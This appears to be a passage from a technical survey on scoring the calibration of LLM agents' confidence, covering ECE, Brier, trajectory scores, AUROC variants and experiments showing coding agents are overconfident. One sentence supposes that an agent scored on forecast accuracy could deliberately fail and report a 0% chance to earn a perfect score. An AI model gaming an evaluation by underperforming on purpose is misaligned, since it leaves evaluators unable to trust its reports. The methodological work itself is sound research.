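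A high AUROC may also reflect the length of the agent's runs rather than self-knowledge. Lin and colleagues warn that output length can distort AUROC, and agents' runs vary widely in length. If long runs fail more often, a confidence figure that merely drops as the run goes on will separate successes from failures quite well. An evaluator can check for this by computing AUROC for the number of steps alone and seeing whether the agent's confidence gives a higher AUROC.

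### How bins change ECE

Unlike AUROC and the Brier score, ECE requires bins, and its value depends on the bins chosen. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses 10 bins. Other studies use 15 or 20.

With a single bin, ECE is the absolute difference between mean confidence and the overall success rate. The agent from earlier, which succeeded 35% of the time whether it reported 20% or 50% confidence, therefore has an ECE of 0 with one bin and 0.15 with two. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in the same way inside any bin that is too wide. Raghu and colleagues make the related point that replacing every truthful confidence figure with the average of its bin keeps the binned error at zero but removes all distinctions within the bin.

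Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. Suppose the corrected agent, whose ECE was 0, reports a slightly different figure for each run, such as 0.601 and 0.602, and each run gets its own bin. Every bin then has a success rate of either 0 or 1. A success at about 0.6 contributes a gap of 0.4 and a failure a gap of 0.6, and ECE rises to about 0.45 even though only the last digit of the agent's reports has changed.

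The position of the bin edges also matters. Ten bins of equal width put 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 together in the top bin, where Raghu and colleagues' agent placed most of its confidence figures. The alternative is to choose edges that give each bin the same number of runs. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this version, called adaptive calibration error, alongside ordinary ECE.

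*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) compared equal-width and equal-count bins on data simulated to resemble the outputs of image classifiers. The true calibration error was known, and equal-count bins consistently gave estimates closer to it. However, image classifiers produce finely graded confidence, whereas an agent may say "95%" on half its runs, and equal-count bins would then have to split identical reports arbitrarily. If an agent uses only a handful of round numbers, it makes more sense to give each number its own bin, provided enough runs fall into it.

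### Why small tests exaggerate ECE

Even a perfectly calibrated agent will rarely have an ECE of 0 in a test. An agent with a true 60% chance of success on each of ten tasks will often complete five or seven instead of six. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so lucky and unlucky bins both raise the total instead of cancelling out. If a calibrated agent reports 0.6 confidence on ten tasks and 0.3 on another ten, its expected ECE is about 0.12. With a hundred tasks at each level, it is still about 0.04.

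Using more bins increases this upward bias because each bin holds fewer runs. The expected ECE is around 0.10 for a calibrated agent whose 100 tasks are spread evenly over ten bins. Many agent tests have about 100 tasks, so a reported ECE of 0.10 may mean very little. Roelofs and colleagues found that the bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models. In their simulations, tests with under 500 samples could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 samples. The bias is far too small to explain the gap of almost 40 points that Kaddour and colleagues found on 100 programming tasks, but it could explain a difference between 0.06 and 0.09 on the same number of tasks.

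The bias doesn't cancel when an evaluator compares two agents, either. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the overestimate can differ from model to model, and proposes estimating the excess and subtracting it. This is simplest for squared gaps, where the expected excess in a bin can be estimated as s(1 − s)/(n − 1). In the 20-task example, the subtraction reduces the average squared gap from 0.09 to 0.065, which lowers the typical gap from 30 points to about 25. For the corrected agent, the result is −0.025. An agent's true error can't be negative, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) confirms that estimates of this kind can fall slightly below zero on finite data. The negative result is best read as no sign of miscalibration in this test.

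Another remedy, from Roelofs and colleagues, is to start with a few bins that each hold the same number of predictions, and add more as long as the success rate keeps rising from each bin to the next. To test whether the choice of estimate matters in practice, they used ordinary ECE and their own version to pick the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image models. They picked the right method for three models using ordinary ECE and for seven using their version.

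The Brier and log scores are plain averages over runs, so a small test makes them noisy but doesn't bias them. The reliability and resolution terms in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score square the noise in each group, so on small tests both tend to be too large.

### Intervals for each score

An evaluator can estimate the noise in any of these scores with a bootstrap. The evaluator draws 20 tasks at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and computes the score on that draw. After doing this 1,000 times, the evaluator takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. To compare two agents on the same tasks, it is better to use the same draws for both and record the difference in score each time, so that an unusually hard draw affects both alike. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, uses paired draws with 1,000 resamples for Brier, ECE and AUROC.

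Resampling should draw whole tasks, each with all its runs and steps. Suppose an evaluator records an agent's confidence at 30 steps in each of 100 runs. That gives 3,000 confidence figures but only 100 outcomes, because all the steps of a run share its result. Drawing steps separately would treat the test as if it had 3,000 independent outcomes, and the interval for the success rate would be more than five times too narrow. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automated marking, likewise resamples whole students, keeping each student's answers together. *Test-time Calibration Learning* samples eight responses per question on its smaller test sets to make the scores steadier. That reduces the noise from the model's random choice of words, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 questions.

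For the 20-task example, approximate 95% intervals run from 0.19 to 0.44 for the Brier score and from 0.43 to 0.87 for AUROC. An agent that reported 0.45 on every task would have a Brier score of 0.2475 and an AUROC of 0.5, both inside these intervals. So although the agent in the example is very likely overconfident, these results can't establish that it can distinguish at all between tasks it will complete and tasks it will fail.

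A bootstrap can only draw from the runs observed in the test. If the agent never failed on a task it was 99.9% sure of, no resample will contain such a failure, and the interval for the log score will be too optimistic. If only five of 100 runs failed, AUROC compares the agent's confidence on those five with its confidence on the other 95, and resamples can only repeat the same five failures.

ECE is the hardest case. The corrected agent has an ECE of exactly 0 on its 20 tasks, but only about one resample in 85 reproduces both success rates, and all the others give a positive ECE. The 95% interval therefore excludes zero, which would suggest that an agent with no measured error is miscalibrated.

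In simulations with 100 data points, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* that when the true error was small, bootstrap intervals that should have contained it 90% of the time did so much less often. They derived a different interval from the statistical behavior of a corrected estimate based on squared gaps. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, and theirs ran from 0 to 8.27%. An evaluator would call the model miscalibrated only when using the bootstrap interval, because it excludes zero.

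In another test, four small language models stated their confidence on 100 questions about business ethics. Three of them did not differ significantly from a calibrated model, although their ECEs by the usual formula, with 20 bins, were 13.92%, 9.02% and 7.20%, which many readers would take as evidence of miscalibration. The fourth, with an ECE of 37.26%, did differ significantly. The significance test assumes independent data points, so an evaluator of agents would have to apply it to one confidence figure per task.

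### Which measures to report together

The following table adds one more agent to the example. This agent reports confidence of 0.75 and 0.45 for the two groups of tasks, so it is still overconfident, but only by 15 points.

| Confidence on the two groups of ten tasks | ECE | Brier | Mean log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.315 | −0.89 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 and 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.2475 | −0.69 | 0.65 |
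| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.2475 | −0.69 | 0.50 |

The second and fourth agents have identical Brier scores and, to two decimals, identical log scores. In Murphy's decomposition, the second agent's reliability and resolution are both 0.0225 and cancel, while the fourth agent's are both zero. An engineer who saw only the Brier score would have no reason to prefer either agent, although she could correct only the second, by subtracting 15 points from its confidence. Using ECE alone, she would choose the fourth over the second, and using AUROC alone, she would have no reason to prefer any of the first three.

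ECE and AUROC together distinguish all four agents, but they don't settle which is better overall because they can rank two agents in opposite orders, as they do for the first and fourth. A strictly proper score combines calibration and discrimination on one scale. Raghu and colleagues therefore recommend a proper score as the main result, with AUROC and binned calibration error as supporting diagnostics. *Calibrated?* takes a similar approach, with the Brier score as its main result, and Zhang and colleagues report Brier, ECE and AUROC side by side for agents' whole runs.

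Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable than calibration and less useful for deployment. That is fair when people or programs use an agent's confidence figures as stated. If someone is going to recalibrate the figures first, AUROC better indicates how useful the agent's confidence could be.

A useful report gives the number of tasks, the base rate, the mean confidence, and a reliability diagram with the count in each bin. It also gives the Brier score and AUROC, both with intervals from resampled tasks, and compares the Brier score with that of a constant forecast at the base rate. If it includes ECE, it states the number and type of bins and whether the estimate corrects for small samples. The log score is worth adding, with its cap stated, when the difference between 99% and 99.9% confidence matters. The report also states whether anyone recalibrated the confidence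 figures before scoring, and on which tasks.

Developers rarely publish even the simplest calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. GPT-4's earlier technical report did include some. Most benchmarks already record whether each answer was right, so many would only need to collect a confidence figure for each task as well.

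## Scoring confidence that changes during a task

An agent can report a new confidence figure at every step of a run, and each report has its own correct value. At step t, that value is

q_t = Pr(Y = 1 | h_t),

where Y is the final outcome and h_t is everything that has happened so far: the task, the agent's actions and the environment's responses. An evaluator can estimate q_t by replaying the rest of the run many times.

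This probability can fall as well as rise. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing a household task when it opens a cupboard to look for a mug. If the mug is there, the chance rises to 90%, and if not, it drops to 40%. These figures are consistent only if the mug is in the cupboard 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. At every step, the current chance is the average of the chances that might come next, weighted by how likely each is. A calibrated agent can therefore expect its confidence to move, but it can't expect it to move up. If an agent's confidence climbs by ten points on average between two steps, its figures were wrong at one of them or at both. (For this check, a run that ends between the two steps counts as 1 or 0, depending on its outcome.)

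### Why step confidences cannot be multiplied

Some agents report only the chance that the current step will work. Multiplying those chances doesn't give the chance that the whole run will succeed if the steps depend on each other. In the coin example from Lin and colleagues, two steps depend on the same toss and each has a 1/2 chance of working, so the product is 1/4. But the run succeeds 1/2 of the time if both steps need heads, and never if they need opposite sides.

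Multiplication does work when the second figure is the chance that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 did. That chance is 1 if both steps need heads and 0 if they need opposite sides, so the products are 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and 1/2 × 0 = 0, both correct. For longer runs in which one failed step ruins everything,

Pr(Y = 1) = Π Pr(step t succeeds | every earlier step succeeded).

This holds no matter how strongly the steps depend on each other. Calibrated step confidences are usually a different quantity, because they describe all runs that reach the step, including those in which something has already gone wrong. The agent often can't tell whether something has gone wrong, since an early error may leave no visible trace.

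Lin and colleagues work out how far apart the two quantities can be. Let p be the share of all runs in which a given step succeeds, R the chance that every step before it succeeded, and ρ the correlation between those two events. Among runs with no earlier failure, the step's success rate exceeds p by

ρ √(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R) / R).

Suppose a step succeeds 90% of the time overall, and its success has a weak correlation of 0.1 with the run having gone well so far. Early in a run, when R is still 90%, the step succeeds 91% of the time in runs that have gone well, one percentage point above its overall rate. Late in a run, when R has fallen to 10%, it succeeds 99% of the time in such runs, nine points above its overall rate. A correlation that hardly matters at first can therefore make the product of the step probabilities inaccurate by the end.

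Researchers have rarely measured this correlation. It was positive in ALFWorld. Lin and colleagues also looked for it in chains of separate questions, but found it in only one of four conditions, with an interval that barely excluded zero. The questions in that condition shared a context, so the model could reuse its earlier reasoning.

Positive correlation between errors makes the product of the success rates too low. If an agent's multiplied confidences are far too high, correlated errors can't be the whole explanation, and the evaluator should check the step confidences themselves.

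### Calibration at checkpoints

It is simpler to ask the agent for its chance of completing the whole task and compare each answer with the run's outcome. No one then has to decide whether opening the wrong cupboard was a correct step. For this purpose Lin and colleagues define trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. A checkpoint is a moment at which the evaluator records the agent's confidence. The evaluator chooses checkpoints by a rule that ignores the confidence figures, such as "every step", and sorts the figures from all runs into bins. Then

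TC-ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |s_b − c_b|,

where n is the total number of checkpoints, n_b the number in bin b, c_b their mean confidence and s_b the share of them that belong to successful runs. This is ordinary ECE with checkpoints in place of tasks, so its value also depends on the bins and is too high in small samples. A run with 40 checkpoints counts ten times as much as a run with four. Lin and colleagues therefore also report a version in which every run has the same total weight.

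Pooling checkpoints from different stages can hide large errors. Suppose an agent starts 100 runs and succeeds in 60. At step 5, all 100 runs are still going and the agent reports 50% confidence in each, so it is 10 points underconfident. At step 40, only 50 runs are still going, and 15 of those will succeed. The agent still reports 50%, so it is 20 points overconfident. The pooled data contain 150 reports of 50%, and 75 of them belong to successful runs, so TC-ECE is zero.

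Lin and colleagues recommend computing the error separately for each step number, or for bands of steps, and reporting the average and largest of these errors with the number of checkpoints behind each. They also report the signed gap (mean confidence minus success rate), which in the example is −10 points at step 5 and +20 at step 40. The bands have to be based on the step number or the share of the step limit used up, because the fraction of the run completed isn't known until the run ends.

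The experiments cover four models in three settings, with runs of up to 50 steps. In the first setting, the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document. The agent had at most six steps, and at each one it could search for a page or give its answer. It also reported its confidence in the current action and its estimated chance of answering the question correctly at every step. The runs produced 954 checkpoints, and the agent answered 65.7% of the questions correctly.

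| Confidence figure | TC-ECE | Largest error at one step number | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of final success | 0.125 | 0.289 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| The same after recalibration | 0.028 | 0.260 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Running product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.167 | 0.226 | 0.630 |

The agents' stated confidence had a slightly worse Brier score than the 0.25 an agent would get by always saying 50%. Recalibration removed most of the pooled error but barely reduced the largest error at a single step number.

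Some of that largest error is noise, since few runs reach the later steps. To find out how much, Lin and colleagues simulated an agent that was perfectly calibrated at every step and had the same number of checkpoints. In the original figures, the largest error was 2.3 times the pooled error, a ratio that would often arise by chance (p = 0.45), but in the recalibrated figures it was 9.3 times, which would almost never happen by chance (p = 0.001). Correcting an agent's confidence without accounting for the step can therefore make that confidence look calibrated overall while leaving it badly wrong at particular steps.

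The running product did better than the agent's direct estimate on all four measures, although there is no theoretical reason to trust it. Two thirds of the runs had exactly three steps, so errors had little time to build up. The product also falls at every step, so it partly reflects how long the run has lasted.

Lin and colleagues compared the agents' stated confidence with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone, fitted on other runs. The baseline uses no information about the task or what the agent has done, yet the agents' confidence did not consistently outperform it across the configurations tested. The comparison is fair because an observer would know the step number during the run. A baseline that used the run's final length would be unfair, because that length is known only after the run ends and in many environments is almost enough to predict the outcome.

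The experiments also showed overconfidence that appeared only late in runs. It was clearest in the signed gaps and not visible in the pooled figures. The authors present these results as a demonstration of the method and did not test any of the more elaborate ways of estimating confidence. The Qwen model dates from 2024, though they repeated the HotpotQA test with a frontier model.

An agent can become more overconfident during a run even if its confidence doesn't rise. Hathidara tested an untrained model with seven billion parameters in ALFWorld. Its mean confidence was about 48% both in the first three steps and over all steps. Successful runs accounted for 20% of its confidence reports in the first three steps but only 6% over all steps, because failed runs last much longer and so produce more reports. Mean confidence was therefore 28 percentage points too high in the first three steps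 and 42 points too high overall.

### The Trajectory Proper Score

Like ordinary ECE, TC-ECE can be zero for an agent that reports the base rate at every step of every run. The Trajectory Proper Score (TPS) from Raghu and colleagues instead gives each report a strictly proper score and adds up the results:

TPS = Σ w_t S(c_t, Y).

Here c_t is the confidence at step t, and S is a strictly proper score in which higher is better, such as the log score or the Brier score with its sign reversed. The weights w_t are positive and add up to 1. Raghu and colleagues' default gives early steps more weight, since a misleading figure early on can still affect what happens next:

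w_t = 2(T − t + 1) / (T(T + 1)),

where T is the number of steps. In a run of four steps, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the agent reports 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 and the run succeeds, the log scores of the four reports are −0.69, −0.51, −1.20 and −0.22, and the TPS is −0.69.

We can prove that TPS is strictly proper by considering each step separately. Given everything that has happened up to step t, the run will succeed with probability q_t, so reporting q_t gives a better expected score at that step than any other report. Since every weight is positive, a loss at one step can't be made up at another, and the only way to get the best expected total is to report the true probability at every step. This holds even though all the reports share one outcome and may depend heavily on each other, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

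The proof requires weights that are fixed in advance, but the default weights depend on how long the run turns out to be. Raghu and colleagues say the theorem should be read as applying to each run length separately. But an agent at step 1 doesn't know the length, and length often depends on success. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success, and its runs take 9 steps when they succeed and 29 when they fail. The first report then has a weight of 0.2 in successful runs and 0.067 in failed ones. Success counts three times as much as failure, so the agent gets the best expected score at step 1 by reporting 75% instead of 50%. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating the weights from the step number and the fixed step limit, which are the same for every run.

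A more common approach is to reduce the confidence reports from a run to one figure, such as the average or the lowest, and score that. Raghu and colleagues show that this can penalize an honest agent. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% at step 1 and then moves to either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. An honest agent reports these figures, so its average is 60% or 40%. That is 10 points away from the true chance at step 2, which adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. An agent that exaggerates its second report to 90% or 10% has an average of exactly 70% or 30% and gets a better score.

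Scoring the lowest report has a similar flaw. When the chance rises to 70%, the honest agent's lowest report is 50%, which adds 0.04 to its expected Brier score. An agent that falsely claims 100% at step 1 avoids this penalty, because its second report is then always the lower one. Scoring only the last report doesn't penalize honesty, but the agent can then report anything before the end without affecting its score.

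In their τ²-bench test, Raghu and colleagues applied the log version of TPS to 201 completed runs by the model Gemma 4 31B, which succeeded 44.3% of the time. Recalibration changed AUROC by only 0.010, about 0.3 standard errors, but improved the log score by 5.67 nats, about 43 standard errors. A *nat* is the unit of the log score when the logarithm is natural. Losing one nat means giving the actual outcome a probability smaller by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

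The original score was −6.35 nats, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.17% each time. Recalibration raised the score to −0.68, equivalent to 51%. A constant forecast at the base rate scores −0.69, or 50%. Recalibration lowered stated confidences of 90%, 95% and 100% to 33%, 34% and 47%.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the confidence cap, which Raghu and colleagues set at 0.999999. With that cap, the penalty for a failure at "100%" confidence is 13.8 nats. A cap of 0.999 would cut the improvement roughly in half. The Brier score needs no cap and leads to the same conclusion. Its average fell from 0.543 to 0.243 after recalibration, compared with 0.247 for the constant forecast.

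In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, a shorter account of the same work, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey warn that an agent's confidence can look acceptable on standard measures and still be badly wrong as a probability. A system that hands a task to a human when confidence drops below 80% would not have done so at any of the three confidence figures this agent mostly used.

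### Runs that stop before the outcome is known

How to score a run that reaches its step limit depends on what the agent was asked. If the agent was asked whether it would succeed within 30 steps, a run unfinished after 30 steps has failed, and the evaluator can score it 0. Lin and colleagues scored the 12 HotpotQA runs that never gave an answer this way. Raghu and colleagues asked in their prompt whether the task would *eventually* be solved, and reaching a step limit doesn't answer that question.

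For such a run, they replace the missing outcome with the chance that the agent would have succeeded if it had continued. Call this chance q_Z, where Z is the step at which the run stopped. Each report before the cutoff then gets

q_Z S(c_t, 1) + (1 − q_Z) S(c_t, 0).

If an agent reported 60% and the stopped run's chance of success, q_Z, was 25%, the report's log score would be 0.25 ln 0.6 + 0.75 ln 0.4, or −0.81. The score remains strictly proper for reports made before the cutoff if q_Z is correct.

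The method assumes that, for a given task, the time of the cutoff is unrelated to when the run would have been decided. It also assumes that, once the evaluator knows what happened up to the cutoff, the fact that the run was stopped there gives no further information about its chance of success. Both assumptions are most plausible when limits on steps or computing are fixed in advance. They fail when a monitor stops runs because they seem to be failing, or when an agent ends its own run by producing unusable output. Raghu and colleagues therefore left out the 192 WebShop runs with unreadable output. Of the other 308 runs, 145 (47%) had reached the limit of 30 steps.

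The completed runs took 9.9 steps on average, but the agent's mean confidence differed by less than one percentage point between the two groups. Its confidence apparently did little to predict which tasks would exhaust its budget.

Raghu and colleagues set q_Z to zero for these runs instead of estimating it, which treats every cut-off run as a failure. The average log score of the recalibrated confidence was −0.816 on the completed runs alone and −0.657 with the cut-off runs included. The score rose without any improvement in the agent's forecasting. Its recalibrated confidence averaged about 38%, and a 38% forecast scores only −0.48 when a run fails, so the assumed failures raised the average. Another signal, the probability the model gave to its own output, averaged about 70% after recalibration, and including the cut-off runs lowered its score by 2.07 nats. Treating cut-off runs as failures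 therefore favors low confidence over high confidence, regardless of how those runs would have ended.

Raghu and colleagues tested the assumption that runs cut off at the step limit had zero chance of success by resuming 100 HotpotQA runs that had reached their seven-step limit, up to ten times each. In the 87 runs with enough usable continuations, the average chance of success was 24%. About two thirds of these runs never succeeded, but 23% succeeded in more than half of their continuations. Using the measured chances of success instead of zero lowered the score of the recalibrated confidence from −0.469 to −0.574 and raised the score of the original, higher confidence from −1.925 to −1.287.

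Raghu and colleagues prove that setting q_Z to zero gives a score that is strictly proper for a different target, the chance that the run will both succeed and finish before the cutoff. That target may be better for a user who will not pay for more than 30 steps, provided the agent knows about the limit when it answers.

### How late steps and easy tasks inflate AUROC

An evaluator can compute AUROC over steps by labeling each step with its run's outcome, but an agent can then score high without noticing how its attempt is going.

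Suppose successful runs last 10 steps and failed runs last 50, and the agent lowers its confidence by one point at each step. Four fifths of the steps in failed runs come after step 10, where confidence is lower than at any step of a successful run. The remaining fifth have the same confidence values as the steps of successful runs. AUROC is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, the same score a step counter would get.

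Easy tasks have a similar effect. Suppose an agent completes an easy task in four of five attempts and a hard task in one of five. It reports 80% confidence throughout every attempt at the easy task and 20% throughout every attempt at the hard one. If all attempts take the same number of steps, AUROC is 0.80, even though the agent's confidence doesn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

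Hathidara separates these effects by changing which steps AUROC compares. *Pooled* AUROC compares every step of a successful run with every step of a failed run, so it mixes the effects of task difficulty, the stage of the run and the quality of the attempt. *Between-task* AUROC replaces each confidence value with the agent's mean confidence for that task. All steps of a task then have the same value, so only differences between tasks can raise the AUROC above 0.5.

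*Within-task* AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and averages the results:

within-task AUROC = (1/M) Σ AUROC_s,

where M is the number of tasks with at least one success and one failure, and AUROC_s is the value for task s. Difficulty no longer matters, but the length of the attempts still does. *Depth-matched within-task* AUROC removes that influence too, by comparing confidence only at the same step of the same task. It computes a separate AUROC for each combination of task and step with both outcomes present, and averages them. In the example with the easy and the hard task, the pooled and between-task values are both 0.80, and both within-task values are 0.50.

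As a check, Hathidara computes the same measures for a baseline that knows only the step number and ranks earlier steps higher. These are the results for the untrained seven-billion-parameter agent on 128 ALFWorld tasks:

| AUROC version | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.740 |
| Pooled, step number only | 0.499 | 0.817 |
| Between-task | 0.825 | 0.884 |
| Within-task | 0.606 | 0.651 |
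| Within-task, step number only | – | 0.750 |
| Depth-matched within-task | – | 0.633 |

Over all steps, the step number alone predicted success better than the agent's confidence did, both in the pooled comparison and within tasks. In the first three steps, only the agent's confidence was useful. The high between-task value shows that it mostly distinguished hard tasks from easy ones at that stage. It did so only after the agent's first action. In a separate check where the model always chose its most probable output, the agent reported exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks.

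The depth-matched value of 0.633 has a 95% interval from 0.565 to 0.715, so the agent's confidence separated its successful attempts from its failed ones to some extent. A model twice the size got 0.616 on the same measure, but the larger model's within-task AUROC in its first three steps was 0.456, with an interval that included 0.5. The within-task values also rest on few tasks, because each model usually succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every one. Only 20 of the 128 tasks had both successful and failed attempts by the smaller model, and 22 by the larger one.

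The step number should influence a calibrated agent's confidence, because a run still going at step 45 of 50 has a poor chance of success. But anyone monitoring the run can already see the step number, and can often learn from past results which tasks are hard. The depth-matched value shows whether the agent's confidence adds information beyond this, which matters most to someone deciding whether to stop a particular attempt. The between-task value in the early steps is more relevant to deciding which tasks to give the agent.

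## What agents say about their own chances, and how often they are right

A calibration score uses the confidence that an agent reports, and that number depends partly on how the evaluator asks for it. The evaluator chooses the wording and scale of the question, when to ask it, and whether to ask the agent doing the work or a fresh copy of the model.

### Ways of asking

In their simplest experiment, Barkan and colleagues showed a model a Python problem and asked, before it tried to solve it, how likely it was to succeed in one attempt. The instructions warned that failing after predicting success would be a "very costly mistake", which was meant to encourage careful estimates without telling the model to lower its numbers. For longer tasks, they told the agent that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not its success. An agent that took this too literally could fail on purpose,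 report a 0% chance of success and get a perfect forecasting score, but the instructions also told it to try its best.

Small changes in wording can also affect agents' forecasts. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents can predict how long they will work. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed one model's forecasts by about 11% and another's by 7%. Those forecasts were in minutes, but there is no obvious reason why probabilities would be less sensitive to wording.

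Most evaluators ask models to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and models favor round numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On one set, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

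A number from 0 to 100 may be a predicted score rather than a probability. In one experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents "How well did you do?" and compared the answer with the share of hidden tests that the agent's program passed. An agent that expects to pass 80% of the tests should answer 80, but if the task counts as solved only when every test passes, it should put its chance of success close to zero.

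The evaluator can also read the probability that the model assigns to its answer, without asking how confident it is. For three models, Michael and colleagues found that these probabilities were about as well calibrated as the stated ones, or slightly worse. They warn against this method when the model reasons in writing first. Once it has written that the answer should be C, it will almost always assign C a high probability, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

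Asking before the run has a similar problem, because a reasoning model can solve a short programming task in its hidden reasoning before it reports its confidence. Barkan and colleagues therefore switched reasoning off for short tasks and tested reasoning models only on tasks that need many tool calls.

On those longer tasks, they asked the working agent the question after every tool call. Kaddour and colleagues instead asked a fresh agent running the same model each time. A fresh agent isn't committed to the approach already taken, and its answer can't affect the run, but it misses anything the working agent learned that left no trace. To measure how much this choice matters, an evaluator would have to ask both agents the same question about the same runs.

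### Four ways of asking about 100 patches

The tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' test are substantial, with solutions changing an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100 tasks. New agents running the same models then estimated the chance of success in four ways.

Before the run, the agent saw the task description and could read and search the code, but not execute it. During the run, it saw the work so far and considered whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. Afterwards, it saw the task description and the finished patch, already applied to the code. The last method used the same material, but the agent was instructed to look for problems before giving a number. The averages were as follows.

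| Moment and method | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the run, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Seventeen of the eighteen averages are too high. The exception is Claude's 17% late in the run, which is ten points too low. Gemini's 99% before the run is extreme, and an agent that is nearly certain of everything can't indicate which tasks are harder.

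The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across models and methods, agents gave 62% of failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success, but gave only 11% of successful attempts less than a 30% chance. An engineer who relied on these estimates would accept many bad patches and reject few good ones.

The next table adds the scores for calibration and discrimination, with 95% intervals for AUROC where the paper gives them.

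| Model and method | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, before | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| GPT, after | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| GPT, looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini, before | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemini, after | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Gemini, looking for bugs | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude, before | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
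| Claude, after | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Claude, looking for bugs | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All nine Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that an agent would get by always saying 50%. The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance. Whether the agents can tell which tasks they will succeed at is much less certain. Most of the AUROC intervals include 0.5, the value expected from guessing, so most of these agents may have been guessing. The intervals are wide because each model had only 22 to 35 successes.

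In all three models, the agent that had seen only the task was slightly better at telling successes from failures than the one reviewing the patch. Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern suggestive but note that no single difference is significant. If the two methods were equally good and the models' results were independent, the same method would still come out ahead in all three models a quarter of the time. The models were tested on the same tasks, which makes chance agreement more likely.

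The proposed explanation is that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. The reviewer saw a tidy patch with a name filled in and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

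A second opinion from another model may not help much. Before the run, the three models made the same prediction (above or below 50%) on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models favor their own work, by having GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches for 25 tasks. Both preferred GPT's patches. GPT gave them 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave them 91% and its own 72%. GPT also succeeded more often in the full test, so its preference for its own patches may not be favoritism.

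### Doubt in the middle of a run

A calibrated agent's average confidence over the same 100 runs should equal its success rate at every checkpoint. Claude succeeded in 27% of them, but its average confidence fell from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's.

Average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five points throughout, so the growing doubt did little to identify the runs that were going wrong. Claude's drop was weakly correlated with the outcome, but in the wrong direction. Its confidence fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones. A rule that stopped runs after a large drop would therefore have stopped slightly more of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

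Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two. But it had only 22 successes, so the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.78 around the 0.64.

Confidence then rose by 26 points for GPT and 44 for Claude once the patch was finished, even though the runs and their outcomes were the same. The agents had different material and instructions at the two stages. The agent checking a run in progress saw all the false starts and was told to look for confusion, while the reviewer saw only the result. An unfinished repair may look worse than a finished one, whether or not it is heading toward a working patch.

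### Looking for bugs first

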